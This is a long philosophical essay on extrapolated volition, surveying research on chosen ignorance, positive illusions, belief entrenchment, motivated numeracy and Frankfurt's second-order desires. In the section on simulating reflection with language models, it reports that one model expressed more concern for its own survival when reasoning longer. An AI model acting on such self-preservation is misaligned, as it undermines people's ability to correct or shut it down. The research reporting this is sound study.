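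Some ideals depend on ignorance. Anna's loyalty does, if being loyal means never asking her brother for proof. A religious faith that values belief without evidence does too, because a proof that God exists would confirm the belief but make that kind of faith impossible. Impartiality can also depend on ignorance. American courts generally don't let jurors hear about a defendant's earlier crimes, and a juror who wants to judge fairly may be glad not to know.

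Paternity tests are a more ordinary example. In *Uncertainty about paternity*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2024) point out that a man may regret a test even if it confirms that the child is his, because he has offended his partner by mistrusting her. They interviewed representative samples of 969 people in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. On average, the Germans guessed that about 10% of fathers wrongly believe a child is theirs, and the Spaniards about 20%. Yet only 4% of fathers in each country had ordered a test. Among men without children, 38% of the Germans and 33% of the Spaniards said they would order one if they had a child.

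Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero predicted this gap because they thought regret feels closer to men who are already fathers. But the fathers reported what they had done, while the other men reported what they imagined they would do, and people often imagine doing more than they do. A father who hasn't ordered a test may also just be confident, or may never have thought about it. The survey therefore fits the idea that some men's trust depends on not checking, but it can't show how many men this applies to.

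In these cases, the verdict depends on how each person answers the advance question. If Anna says she would stop wanting to be so trusting if her brother were cheating her, learning about the fraud corrects her ideal. If she says that loyalty means the cheating wouldn't matter, learning about it is a loss, even though her brother is robbing her. This result is uncomfortable, but avoiding it would require relying on somebody else's view of loyalty.

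Extrapolation leaves Anna's ideal intact as long as nobody acts on the result, because only the imagined Anna learns anything and the actual Anna never asks for proof. If an AI finds out that her brother is lying and blocks the payment, she has in effect used a machine to check up on him, and she will probably guess why the money didn't go through. It is more helpful to consider, as Railton does, what the informed self would want for the actual one. If a man's informed self knew that the child was his, he could want the actual man to go on trusting his partner without a test. If he knew that the child wasn't his, he might want the actual man to find out, and the actual man couldn't follow that advice and also keep the trust.

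### How common it is not to want to know

Wanting to remain ignorant is common. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero interviewed 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain face to face about ten events. In Germany, 87.7% didn't want to know when they would die, and 89.5% didn't want to know when their partner would. Asked to imagine that they had just married, 86.5% didn't want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. For pleasant matters, such as the sex of an unborn child, between 40% and 70% preferred ignorance, depending on the question. Only 1% of participants wanted to know everything.

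Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain this by anticipated regret. The value of each possible answer is the benefit of knowing it minus the harm, and not knowing has a value of zero. The person avoids the option with the greatest possible regret. In their example, a 50-year-old considers asking when he will die. Learning that he will die very young is worth −50 to him, an average lifespan 0, and a long life +20. He could regret asking by as much as 50, but not asking by only 20, the value of the good news he might miss, so he prefers not to know. A 20-year-old for whom the values are −10, 0 and +10 would be indifferent.

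This rule ignores probability, so even a small chance of terrible news can stop someone from asking. The surveys tested the theory indirectly, without measuring these values. The theory predicts that people who avoid risks and buy optional insurance will also be more likely to choose ignorance, and in the surveys they were.

The survey questions were about particular events, and respondents could do little about most of them. *Embodied Irrationality?* distinguishes avoiding a specific fact for a specific reason from willful ignorance more generally, and Anna's refusal ever to ask for proof is closer to a general policy. The surveys are also about regret, and a man who doesn't want to know the date of his death is probably not protecting an ideal of himself as someone who doesn't know it.

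### Protecting a self-image

Experiments on generosity come closer to self-ideals. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* describes the original game, in which a player chooses between $5 each for himself and another person, or $6 for himself and $1 for the other. In a second version, the player sees only his own $5 and $6. The other person's amounts may be swapped, in which case the $6 option is better for both. The player can find out for free but doesn't have to.

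*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combines 56 results from experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. 40% of participants didn't look, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information automatically. Vu and colleagues interpret this partly as a search for excuses, because a player who doesn't look can take the $6 and still think of himself as fair. Vu has since suggested that strongly moral language makes such avoidance more likely by threatening people's self-image, and that researchers should test this.

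The motive is hard to infer from the result. A player who hasn't looked can see only that $6 is more than $5, so he will normally take the $6 even if he skipped looking only because he was bored. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tried to separate the motives by giving 878 online participants several decisions each. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% chose not to see the charity's share. When they divided money between two charities, 20.4% chose not to look, although they had nothing to gain. When one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13.5% didn't look.

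Self-image can explain only some of this. When participants' own money was involved, about 41% of the choices to stay ignorant came from people who looked in both of the other situations. Roughly half of these people chose generously when they could see everything and selfishly when they could look away. Tho Pesch and colleagues therefore attribute about 21% of the ignorance to a wish to be selfish without appearing so. The figure is approximate, because they inferred motives from patterns of choice and the people who dropped out of the study tended to be less generous. But it is well above zero, and the choices behind it are consistent with people protecting their self-image from a fact.

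The experiments don't show knowledge destroying an ideal. Participants behaved more generously when they knew the consequences, so the information seems to have made the ideal of fairness harder to ignore. It threatened their belief that they were already living up to that ideal. Someone like this might benefit from the informational condition, at least with respect to fairness, even though they avoid information in practice.

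### Positive illusions

Full knowledge might do more general damage, however, if people need flattering beliefs about themselves to function. The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988) that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They believed these illusions help people be happy, care about others and work productively.

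Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder disagreed with Taylor and Brown in *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality* (1995). They compared people's descriptions of themselves with those of friends and trained observers, and found that people with inflated self-views had poorer social skills and were less well adjusted, both years before the comparison and years after it. Taylor and Brown had also relied on the finding that mildly depressed people judge their control over events more accurately than others do. Dev and colleagues repeated the classic experiment on this in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022) and did not find the effect.

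Larger studies have since supported part of the original claim. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner et al., 2019) combined 299 samples totalling almost 127,000 participants. People who overrated themselves were on average more satisfied and less depressed, and the studies that followed people over time suggested that the inflated self-view came first. Others liked them more at first meeting, but this advantage disappeared on longer acquaintance.

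People may benefit from thinking too well of themselves or merely from thinking well of themselves, though, and the two are difficult to tell apart. Someone who rates herself 8 out of 10 may be equally cheerful whether she deserves an 8 or a 6. *Is Accurate, Positive, or Inflated Self-Perception Most Advantageous for Psychological Adjustment?* (Humberg et al., 2019) compared the explanations using reasoning and vocabulary tests taken by 2,823 people. A favourable self-view was the best predictor of most measures of adjustment, while exaggeration added little and accuracy had no clear benefit. Money may be different, because mistakes about it have consequences. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (De Meza and Dawson, 2021) followed about 1,600 people in Britain for 18 years and found that those with realistic expectations about their finances had the highest well-being.

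Taylor and Brown were therefore probably right that people with inflated self-views often feel better, but the evidence that the inflation itself helps is much weaker. The difference matters for extrapolation because learning everything would remove the exaggeration, but a person who needs only a favourable view of herself could keep it if there was something to admire.

### After people find out

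Research on avoidance records how people expect to feel, and they may be wrong. Wiggins and colleagues, in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (1992), followed 135 Canadians at risk of this fatal inherited illness. A year later, both the people who had learned that they would probably develop it and those who had learned that they probably wouldn't were less depressed than those who had declined the test or received no clear answer. The people who took the test had chosen to and received counselling, so others might not cope as well. Still, the results suggest that people's dread of a fact is a poor guide to what life will be like after they learn it.

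The people in these studies were far from fully informed. They learned one fact, or had somewhat more accurate self-views than others. The imagined person learns everything, including whatever they were avoiding about their own motives, and could react quite differently from someone who learns a single painful fact. Measures of happiness also don't show what such a person would want. An informed Betty might be less happy than the actual Betty and still be glad to know. She might also want the actual Betty to keep believing that she campaigns from conviction, because the cause is good and needs volunteers.

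## When more thinking hardens a view the person would want revised

Betty and the doctor changed their minds because they learned something, but people can also reach a view they would not want to hold just by thinking. Thinking faster, in Yudkowsky's sense, scales up their biases along with the rest of their thinking. Suppose Fred rechecks a sum only when he dislikes the answer. With ten times the computing power, he can recheck every unwelcome sum ten times, but he will still accept the welcome ones without rechecking them. The deliberative condition alone would not remove this bias.

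### Helen and her lodger

Helen has taken in a lodger, and small sums have started to disappear from a kitchen drawer. She thinks there is an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) that he is the thief. His tattoos are a large part of why she suspects him. She would be ashamed of this if she noticed it, because she wants to be someone who gives people a fair hearing.

Helen already knows plenty of evidence on both sides. The lodger is short of money and goes quiet when she mentions the drawer. But he once ran after her with a purse she had dropped, and her nephew tends to visit on the days when money disappears. Suppose the arguments on the two sides are balanced, and each should change the odds by a factor of 1.2. If Helen thought of five on each side, they would cancel out and leave her odds at 4 to 1.

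However, the arguments she recalls depend on what she believes. At 80%, she recalls eight arguments against the lodger and two in his favour. The net six arguments against him each multiply the odds by 1.2, raising them to about 12 to 1. She is now 92% sure, so nine of the next ten arguments she recalls are against him, and the net eight raise the odds to about 51 to 1. After twenty arguments she is 98% sure, although she has learned nothing new about him. This is entrenchment, the hardening of a view through further reasoning without new evidence that supports it.

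Helen weighed each argument correctly, but she mistakenly assumed that the ones that came to mind were a fair sample of those available. Nobody could find this mistake by examining the arguments one at a time.

Suppose she discovers that the lodger was away on one of the nights when money disappeared. This should divide the odds of his guilt by ten, but it doesn't quite clear him, since she may have miscounted. The order in which she learns and thinks then matters, much as it did for the honest official.

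| What Helen does, in order | Odds that he is the thief | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Learns he was away | 2 to 5 | 29% |
| Recalls ten arguments, then learns | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| Learns, then recalls ten arguments | 1 to 5 | 16% |
| Recalls twenty arguments, then learns | 5 to 1 | 84% |
| Learns, then recalls twenty arguments | 1 to 15 | 6% |

If Helen learns first, her belief that the lodger is guilty falls to 29%, so only three of her next ten arguments are against him and seven are for him. Those arguments lower her belief to 16%. If she thinks first, she ends at 54%. She wants the thief out of her house and would give notice to anyone she thought more likely guilty than not. She therefore wants the lodger to go if she thinks first but to stay if she learns first, although she knows the same facts and has done the same amount of thinking either way. In the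 official's case, knowledge interfered with an ideal. Helen's ideal plays no part in this result, so knowing more and thinking faster can conflict even without the third condition.

With twenty arguments the difference is much larger. If Helen thinks first, she ends at 84%, more suspicious than she was at the start, even though the only fact she has learned is strongly in the lodger's favour. If she learns first, she ends at 6%, which is also wrong, since balanced arguments should have left her at 29%.

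Thinking for long enough might reverse this entrenchment. Suppose there are 34 arguments, seventeen on each side, and Helen never counts one twice. After twenty, she has considered all seventeen against the lodger and only three in his favour. The remaining fourteen all favour him, and they take her from 51 to 1 back to 4 to 1. Entrenchment would then be a temporary stage in a long extrapolation. But this depends on Helen not counting any argument twice, and people often go over the same grievance repeatedly as if it were new. An inventive person can also keep thinking of new arguments for the side she favours indefinitely.

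Self-knowledge would correct this faster. If Helen knew how her memory worked, she would realize that a person who is 80% sure of guilt will recall eight incriminating arguments out of ten even when the arguments are balanced, so recalling eight is no evidence against the lodger. Arbital's later version of extrapolated volition, which adds greater self-knowledge, could help her if she gained that knowledge before she did the thinking or was willing to redo the thinking afterward.

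### Thinking without new information

The psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found something similar in experiments in the 1970s. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) asked 64 students to rate, from −7 to +7, how much they liked various imaginary people, each described only by four or eight adjectives on a card. They then gave each student four of the cards again, two for people the student had moderately liked and two for people they had moderately disliked. After reading each card, half the students thought about the person for 90 seconds, while the others answered general-knowledge questions to keep their minds off the person. Then they all rated the person again.

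After thinking, 52% of the ratings had moved further toward liking or disliking the person, whichever way they already leaned, compared with 39% after the questions. An earlier experiment by Tesser and Conlee had found that this shift became steadily more likely the longer people thought.

The whole effect came from the cards with four adjectives. For these, thinking moved the average rating 0.53 points further from neutral, while distraction moved it 0.34 points back. For the cards with eight adjectives, both groups moved back 0.125 points. Tesser and Cowan had predicted this difference because they believed that people who think about someone add traits that fit their existing impression. Someone who has read that a man is warm and honest may decide he is probably generous too, but the more they have been told about him, the less they have left to add.

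This supports part of the story about Helen, including the suggestion that it is safer to think after learning than before. There is weaker support for the idea that thinking hardens a view by adding thoughts that support it. When Tesser and Cowan asked the students to write down their thoughts, those who had been thinking listed no more thoughts in line with their original impression than those who had been distracted. Tesser and Cowan blamed the method, since the students had unlimited time and could come up with new thoughts as they wrote. They may be right, but the evidence for this mechanism was mostly indirect at the time.

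Thinking may also make attitudes more extreme for other reasons. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) describe Tesser's 1978 account, in which thinking makes a person's beliefs about something more consistently favourable or unfavourable, but they suspect that simply repeating an evaluation, even silently, also makes it more extreme. In *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011) accept that extra time to think often makes attitudes more extreme, and explore whether this depends on how people regard their own thoughts as well as on how many they have.

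The effect also varies with what people want from their thinking. Those who worry about being wrong dwell more on thoughts that go against their attitude, and may become less extreme if those thoughts convince them. If Helen's wish to be fair made her nervous about misjudging the lodger, she might look for arguments on his side. The self-endorsement condition might then correct a bias that the deliberative condition would otherwise amplify.

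The experiments show that thinking alone can push people further in the direction they already lean, which is enough to make the deliberative condition risky. But participants thought about an imaginary stranger for only 90 seconds, so the results can't show how far a year of thought about how to live would take anyone. A more extreme attitude also isn't necessarily a worse one. Somebody who thinks about a cruel man for longer may dislike him more because they understand him better.

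### Do better reasoners polarize more?

A better-known claim is that people who reason well are especially prone to read political evidence in their own side's favour. It comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), which reports an experiment with 1,111 American adults. The researchers measured each person's numeracy, meaning both skill with numbers and a disposition to use them carefully. Then they showed everyone the results of an invented study and asked what the results implied.

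Some participants saw a table showing how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a skin cream. Suppose 200 people who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 people who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. The cream seems to have done harm, because the ratio of people who got better to people who got worse was 2.5 to 1 with it and 5 to 1 without it. Participants could wrongly conclude that the cream worked by comparing the 200 only with the 80 users who got worse, or only with the 100 non-users who got better. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the right answer in the handgun version was sometimes welcome to liberals and sometimes to conservatives.

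Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. More numerate people did much better with the skin cream, whatever their politics. With the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's side. People who had answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the data favoured their side. Among people with only three correct answers, the gap was 25 points. The two gaps differed by 20 points, but with a margin of error of 16.

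Kahan and colleagues explain this by what people stand to lose. One voter's mistake about gun control has almost no effect on policy, but a voter who disagrees with friends about gun control may lose their trust. Careful calculation is also tiring. Numerate people therefore check the quick answer when they dislike it, and find the error, but accept it unchecked when it suits them.

If that explanation is right, the numerate participants went wrong partly because they stopped thinking when they liked the answer, so it matters what sort of extra thinking the deliberative condition adds. An imagined Fred could become more biased if he decides for himself when to use his extra computing power, but less biased if he has to work through every problem to the end, including the ones he thinks he has finished. Yudkowsky's examples don't specify which kind of thinking is added.

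Most attempts to repeat the result have failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, whose own experiment came later, list one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia, six papers that failed to and three with mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), one of the failed attempts, found that people favoured their own side but did not find that numerate people did so more. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's website, replied that one must first establish what the effect is and whether their study was a convincing test of it.

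Researchers disagree about what counts as the motivated numeracy effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and reported that they had replicated the effect, though they did not find that highly numerate people were more polarized. Stagnaro and colleagues count this as a failed replication. That is the right reading for extrapolation, where the worry is that greater ability would push a person further toward the side they already favour.

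The result of Persson, Andersson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) is similarly uncertain. The researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. Stagnaro and colleagues list the result as mixed. But *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), by Maguire, Persson and colleagues, shares some of the same authors and says that a recent preregistered replication, apparently the same one, found no evidence for the pattern. Neither description gives Kahan and colleagues much support.

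Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) raised a different problem in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. People with different politics also have different beliefs about the facts. A liberal who doubts a table showing that gun bans increase crime may be defending her side, or she may have read a lot about gun bans and find the result surprising. Checking a surprising result is sensible, and someone good with numbers may be more likely to find a reason to reject it. In three studies that controlled statistically for people's prior beliefs, political identity still affected reasoning, but there was no evidence that greater cognitive ability increased its effect. Greater ability did fairly consistently increase the effect of prior beliefs.

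The strongest test so far is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Kahan and Peters had suggested that replications failed because their samples were small and didn't represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers agreed that it was representative enough. The study used the numbers from the original table and covered five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

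Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their side. Numeracy also helped, but by practically the same amount whether or not the answer was welcome. On gun control, the original topic, people in the less numerate half were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited them, compared with only 2 points for people in the more numerate half. This is the opposite of what Kahan and colleagues would expect, though the difference could be due to chance. Only taxation leaned in the direction they would expect, and that could be chance too. Stagnaro and colleagues also didn't find that numeracy increased the effect of earlier beliefs, so this part of Tappin and colleagues' results is uncertain as well.

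The claim that better reasoners polarize more therefore has little support, at least for this kind of task. The best-informed and most sophisticated supporters of opposing American parties do often disagree most about the facts, but this may be because they read different things, which would be a problem with their knowledge.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim that matters more here, which is that people interpret evidence in favour of their side and greater ability doesn't reliably stop them. In Stagnaro and colleagues' results, more numerate people gave better answers to both welcome and unwelcome questions, but the gap between the two stayed about the same. *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, a 2024 study, is slightly more encouraging. More numerate participants were better at telling the results of two fictitious studies apart, but the results left unclear whether they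 leaned less toward the conclusion they favoured.

All these experiments compare different people, but the deliberative condition changes one person. Somebody who scores seven on a numeracy test has probably had years of practice at noticing mistakes, and giving extra neurons to somebody who scores three might not have the same effect as that practice.

### When reflection changes what people do

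Sometimes thinking brings people closer to values they would endorse. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, enrolled 1,332 students from four philosophy courses in an experiment on the ethics of eating meat. Cokelet and Singer expected the teaching to reduce the amount of meat the students bought. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because earlier research had found that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors. For example, they don't donate more or answer students' emails more reliably. Philosophy professors are also much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but they report eating it about as often.

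In a study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, about half the students read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, then discussed it for 50 minutes in a small class. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards in the meat group, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

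Many students probably already thought it wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, and the article applied that principle to eating factory-farmed meat. But it also included arguments and facts that may have been new to them, so the class combined the informational and deliberative conditions. All the meat classes had vegetarian teachers, and students could choose to watch a film about factory farms. Agreement that eating such meat is unethical also varied by teacher, from 27% in one teacher's classes to 59% in another's.

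A second study, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), dealt with some of these doubts. It used teachers with a variety of diets and showed the film to only half of the 730 students. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42% among the 113 students with receipts and stayed constant among 226 students who hadn't taken the class. The film may have made the fall larger.

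The first study gave students $10 vouchers for a restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes, but in each group only 10% of those who used them chose a meal without meat. The charity students, who had read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries while others starve, were less inclined than the meat students to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the challenge may have backfired or, more charitably, that the students had only just realized how much they would have to give up.

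Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because they expected students' opinions about it to be unstable. Helen's opinion was also unstable when she was close to 50%. She would have recalled about as many arguments on each side, and a good one from somebody else could have moved her either way. A class may change students but not professors because the professors have already been through the arguments many times and found some way to carry on despite them.

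### Simulating reflection with language models

An AI that extrapolated Fred's volition would have to simulate his thinking, and a language model is an obvious candidate for doing this. But *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) presents tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In one, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models shifted from hours of study, the most useful fact, to others that only sounded relevant. This is nearly the reverse of entrenchment, because the models abandoned a sensible starting point. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned for longer. A simulated Fred who had "thought for a year" might therefore have changed his mind only because the model's reasoning had got worse as it went on.

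Models can also reproduce partisan reasoning. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash and colleagues (2025) told eight models to answer as people with particular political or social identities. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to evaluate evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited that identity, and prompts meant to reduce the bias mostly failed. The largest effect looks considerably bigger than the nine-point gap that Stagnaro and colleagues found in actual Americans. The models may have learned from their training text how partisans are supposed to reason, and then exaggerated it. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so these particular failures may be gone. But the simulation would still be hard to check, because that would require comparing a simulated year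 of thought with people who had really spent the year thinking, and for most of the questions that extrapolation is meant to answer, there are no such people.

### Telling entrenchment from a settled view

A view can be hard to change because it is right. Someone who is 99% sure that smoking causes cancer should not change their view much after one small study finds otherwise, and may be able to say what is probably wrong with the study. So we can't tell whether long reflection improved a view from how firmly the person holds it afterward.

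One common test is whether the person still responds to new evidence. Helen would pass, because even when she is 98% sure, she correctly divides her odds by ten on learning that the lodger was away. But the test can't detect a bias that had already shaped her belief. Studies that compare people with an ideal reasoner can have the same limitation. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand gave Americans new information on political questions and compared their later beliefs with a benchmark for unbiased updating. The results did not fit the idea that sophistication magnifies political bias. This is good evidence about how people handle new information, but the benchmark started from what they already believed, so it couldn't detect any bias in those earlier beliefs.

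A better test is to start Helen from a different belief. If she had begun at 1 to 4, she would have recalled two arguments against the lodger and eight for him, and moved to 1 to 12. Her thinking takes her further in whichever direction she starts, so her conclusion depends on her starting point and is hardly any evidence about the lodger. By contrast, someone adding up a column of figures reaches the same total whatever they guessed first. An AI with a good model of Helen could run her reflection from several starting beliefs and compare the results. She could still be wrong if the results agreed, since every version of her might find tattoos sinister. And if she had good evidence for her original belief, different results wouldn't prove entrenchment, because the AI would have removed that evidence along with the belief. But if she had little evidence and each version just became surer of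 what it started with, the extra thinking should count for very little.

It would also be worth showing Helen the seventeen arguments against the lodger and three in his favour that she had considered, alongside the fourteen in his favour that she hadn't. If she went back to about 4 to 1, her confidence had come from which arguments she had considered. If she explained why each missing argument was weaker than it seemed, her view might be well founded. She could also be making excuses, so it would help to ask her to judge the same arguments about somebody she liked, such as her nephew.

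Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, because people are too ready to interfere with others for their own good. This is a sensible rule for friends, but it protects an entrenched view as well as a sound one. An AI doing the extrapolation would have to look at how the disagreement came about, and whether Helen would want it to look may depend on when it asks. When she is 80% confident and hoping to be fair, she would probably agree to all of these tests, but at 98% she might think them a waste of time.

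## When the wished-for self is mistaken, divided or closed to correction

Helen's wish to give people a fair hearing happened to favour the lodger. But she might have grown up wanting to be someone who isn't easily fooled, and the self-endorsement condition would then have supported searching his room.

Yudkowsky expected people's ideals to lead mostly somewhere good. He distinguishes "human", meaning what people are, from "humane", meaning what they wish they were, and he wants extrapolation to include both. He writes that extrapolating volition seeks out the light in human nature, but adds, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." The doubt is reasonable, since some people wish to be worse than they are.

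### Reading an ideal off a person

An AI can find the diamond by looking in the boxes, but it can learn Fred's self-ideal only by examining Fred. Yudkowsky notes that nobody has a display on the back of the neck showing their volition. In the story of Fred and Steve, the AI finds a belief that Fred would state aloud, a hope for the future, and signs that the hope will grow.

Those signs agree, but in many people they wouldn't. A father may say he wants to be more patient with his children, do nothing about it for ten years, and feel much worse about a missed promotion than about shouting at them. His words, efforts and regrets suggest different ideals. A perfect readout of his brain would include all three, and the AI would still have to decide which described the man he wished to be.

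Even a sincere wish to have some desire is easy to misread. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug himself to understand his patients better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and may even arrange things so that he can't. An AI that gave him the craving and let it drive him to take the drug would have badly misunderstood him. Frankfurt therefore uses a separate term, "second-order volition", for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

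Second-order volitions can also be frivolous. Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form them without serious thought or any moral view of the matter. Someone might leave a cinema wishing to be as ruthless as the film's hero. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, offers a way to discount such wishes, though he had a different purpose. A man who idly wants to flick away a crumb wouldn't mind if the desire vanished, but someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it and will try to revive the desire if it fades. An AI could ignore the filmgoer's wish to be ruthless if he wouldn't mind losing it. This test removes whims but not bad ideals, which people often work hard to keep.

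### Frankfurt and Watson

Even if the AI has found a lasting second-order desire, it still needs a reason to side with that desire against the one it is about. Frankfurt compares two addicts with the same physical craving. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it, but always gives in. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the wish to abstain to win. In Frankfurt's view this makes that wish more truly his own, so he can sensibly say the craving moves him against his will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have both desires too but doesn't care which wins. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, credits this approach with capturing what it is for something to be really one's own.

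Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Adding one to a conflict introduces another competing desire without explaining why that desire should settle the conflict. The addict might notice that he wants not to want the drug, yet not care whether that wish prevails. He would then be a wanton about his second-order desires. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question, as does appealing to any higher order.

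Frankfurt anticipated the objection that each order of desire can be questioned from a higher one. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with one of his desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson calls this reply arbitrary if it just means refusing to go any higher. And if the commitment settles the question, the higher orders aren't needed, because a person can commit himself directly to a course of action without consulting his desires about his desires.

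Frankfurt conceded in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", according to Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He explained it again by comparing it to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the total forever, but he can stop without being arbitrary once he is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person can stop asking whether he endorses his desires once he finds no conflict that further asking would uncover. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles shift in this way from the relation between higher-order and lower-order desires to relations among the higher-order ones. By the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt describes people as wholehearted when they act on the motive they want to act on and no desire of any higher order opposes it.

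This answers the charge of stopping arbitrarily. A wholehearted desire has authority because no part of the person opposes it, which is a better reason than its being about another desire. But a column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone is confident of it, and wholeheartedness has no corresponding standard of correctness. Frankfurt accepts this. He calls the unity of a wholehearted will "purely structural", says it implies nothing about what the person wants, and allows that it could arise by blind chance. So an AI can at most infer from wholeheartedness that an ideal belongs to someone, not that the ideal is good.

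It is also rare. Frankfurt says people are so ambivalent that often the most one can say is that part of them loves a thing and part of them doesn't. To keep the discussion simple, he then assumes that the people he is discussing have no such conflicts. An AI can't assume that about its users, and it most needs to know which desire to side with when a user is in conflict.

Watson himself proposes looking at what people value. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly may want to smash his opponent's face with the racquet, but he sees nothing good in doing so. His values are the principles and aims that he would say, when calm and not deceiving himself, make for a good and defensible life. Guilt is a poor guide to these values. A man brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it when he no longer sees any reason to stay married, but Watson thinks this aversion is no more a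 judgment of value than hunger is.

Watson's proposal would slightly change the self-endorsement condition by having the AI ask Fred what he thinks is worth doing, instead of which desires he would like to have. Fred would probably find this question easier, and it explains why he should listen to the answer. Watson admits, though, that most people haven't really worked out a coherent view of the good life.

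### Huck Finn and Himmler

Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses a case in which a boy's considered judgment is worse than his feelings. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery on a raft. As they get close to where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him for wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. Jim says he will save up to buy his wife, and will get someone to steal his children if their owner won't sell them. Huck is shocked by what he sees as wickedness, and sets off in the canoe to report him. Then Jim calls after him that he is the only friend Jim has. When two men hunting for runaways ask Huck about the man on his raft, he can't bring himself to turn Jim in. He tells them the man is white, and afterwards he is ashamed of his weakness.

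An AI that applied only the self-endorsement condition would send Jim back to Miss Watson. Huck wishes he had the strength to do right, and by "right" he means what his town taught him. With that strength, he would have told the two men the truth. An AI that always sides with a person's ideal will spare Steve, because Fred's ideal opposed his impulse to kill, but it will also betray Jim, because Huck's ideal opposes his impulse to be kind.

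More thinking might not help Jim either. Bennett stresses that Huck's arguments, which appeal to property, gratitude and the law, all support his conscience against his sympathy. Huck has no argument for sparing Jim, only the fact that he can't go through with turning him in. If he reasoned for a year from the principles he has, he might just get better at explaining why Jim must go back. In the novel, Huck thinks it over and concludes that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. So he sees no use in learning to do right, and decides to do whatever comes handiest. This saves Jim, but Bennett thinks Huck loses something by giving up on principles, because they can guide people when their sympathies fail.

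The effect of knowledge alone is harder to predict. Huck already knows how much Jim misses his children, and thinks worse of him for it. Other facts might help Jim more. Huck probably has false beliefs about black people, and later in the novel he expects to go to hell for helping Jim. If his principles depend on beliefs like these, learning the truth would undermine them. But they may depend only on the idea that property is property, which no fact about Jim contradicts. Knowledge is therefore the most likely of the three to help Jim, but it could still fail.

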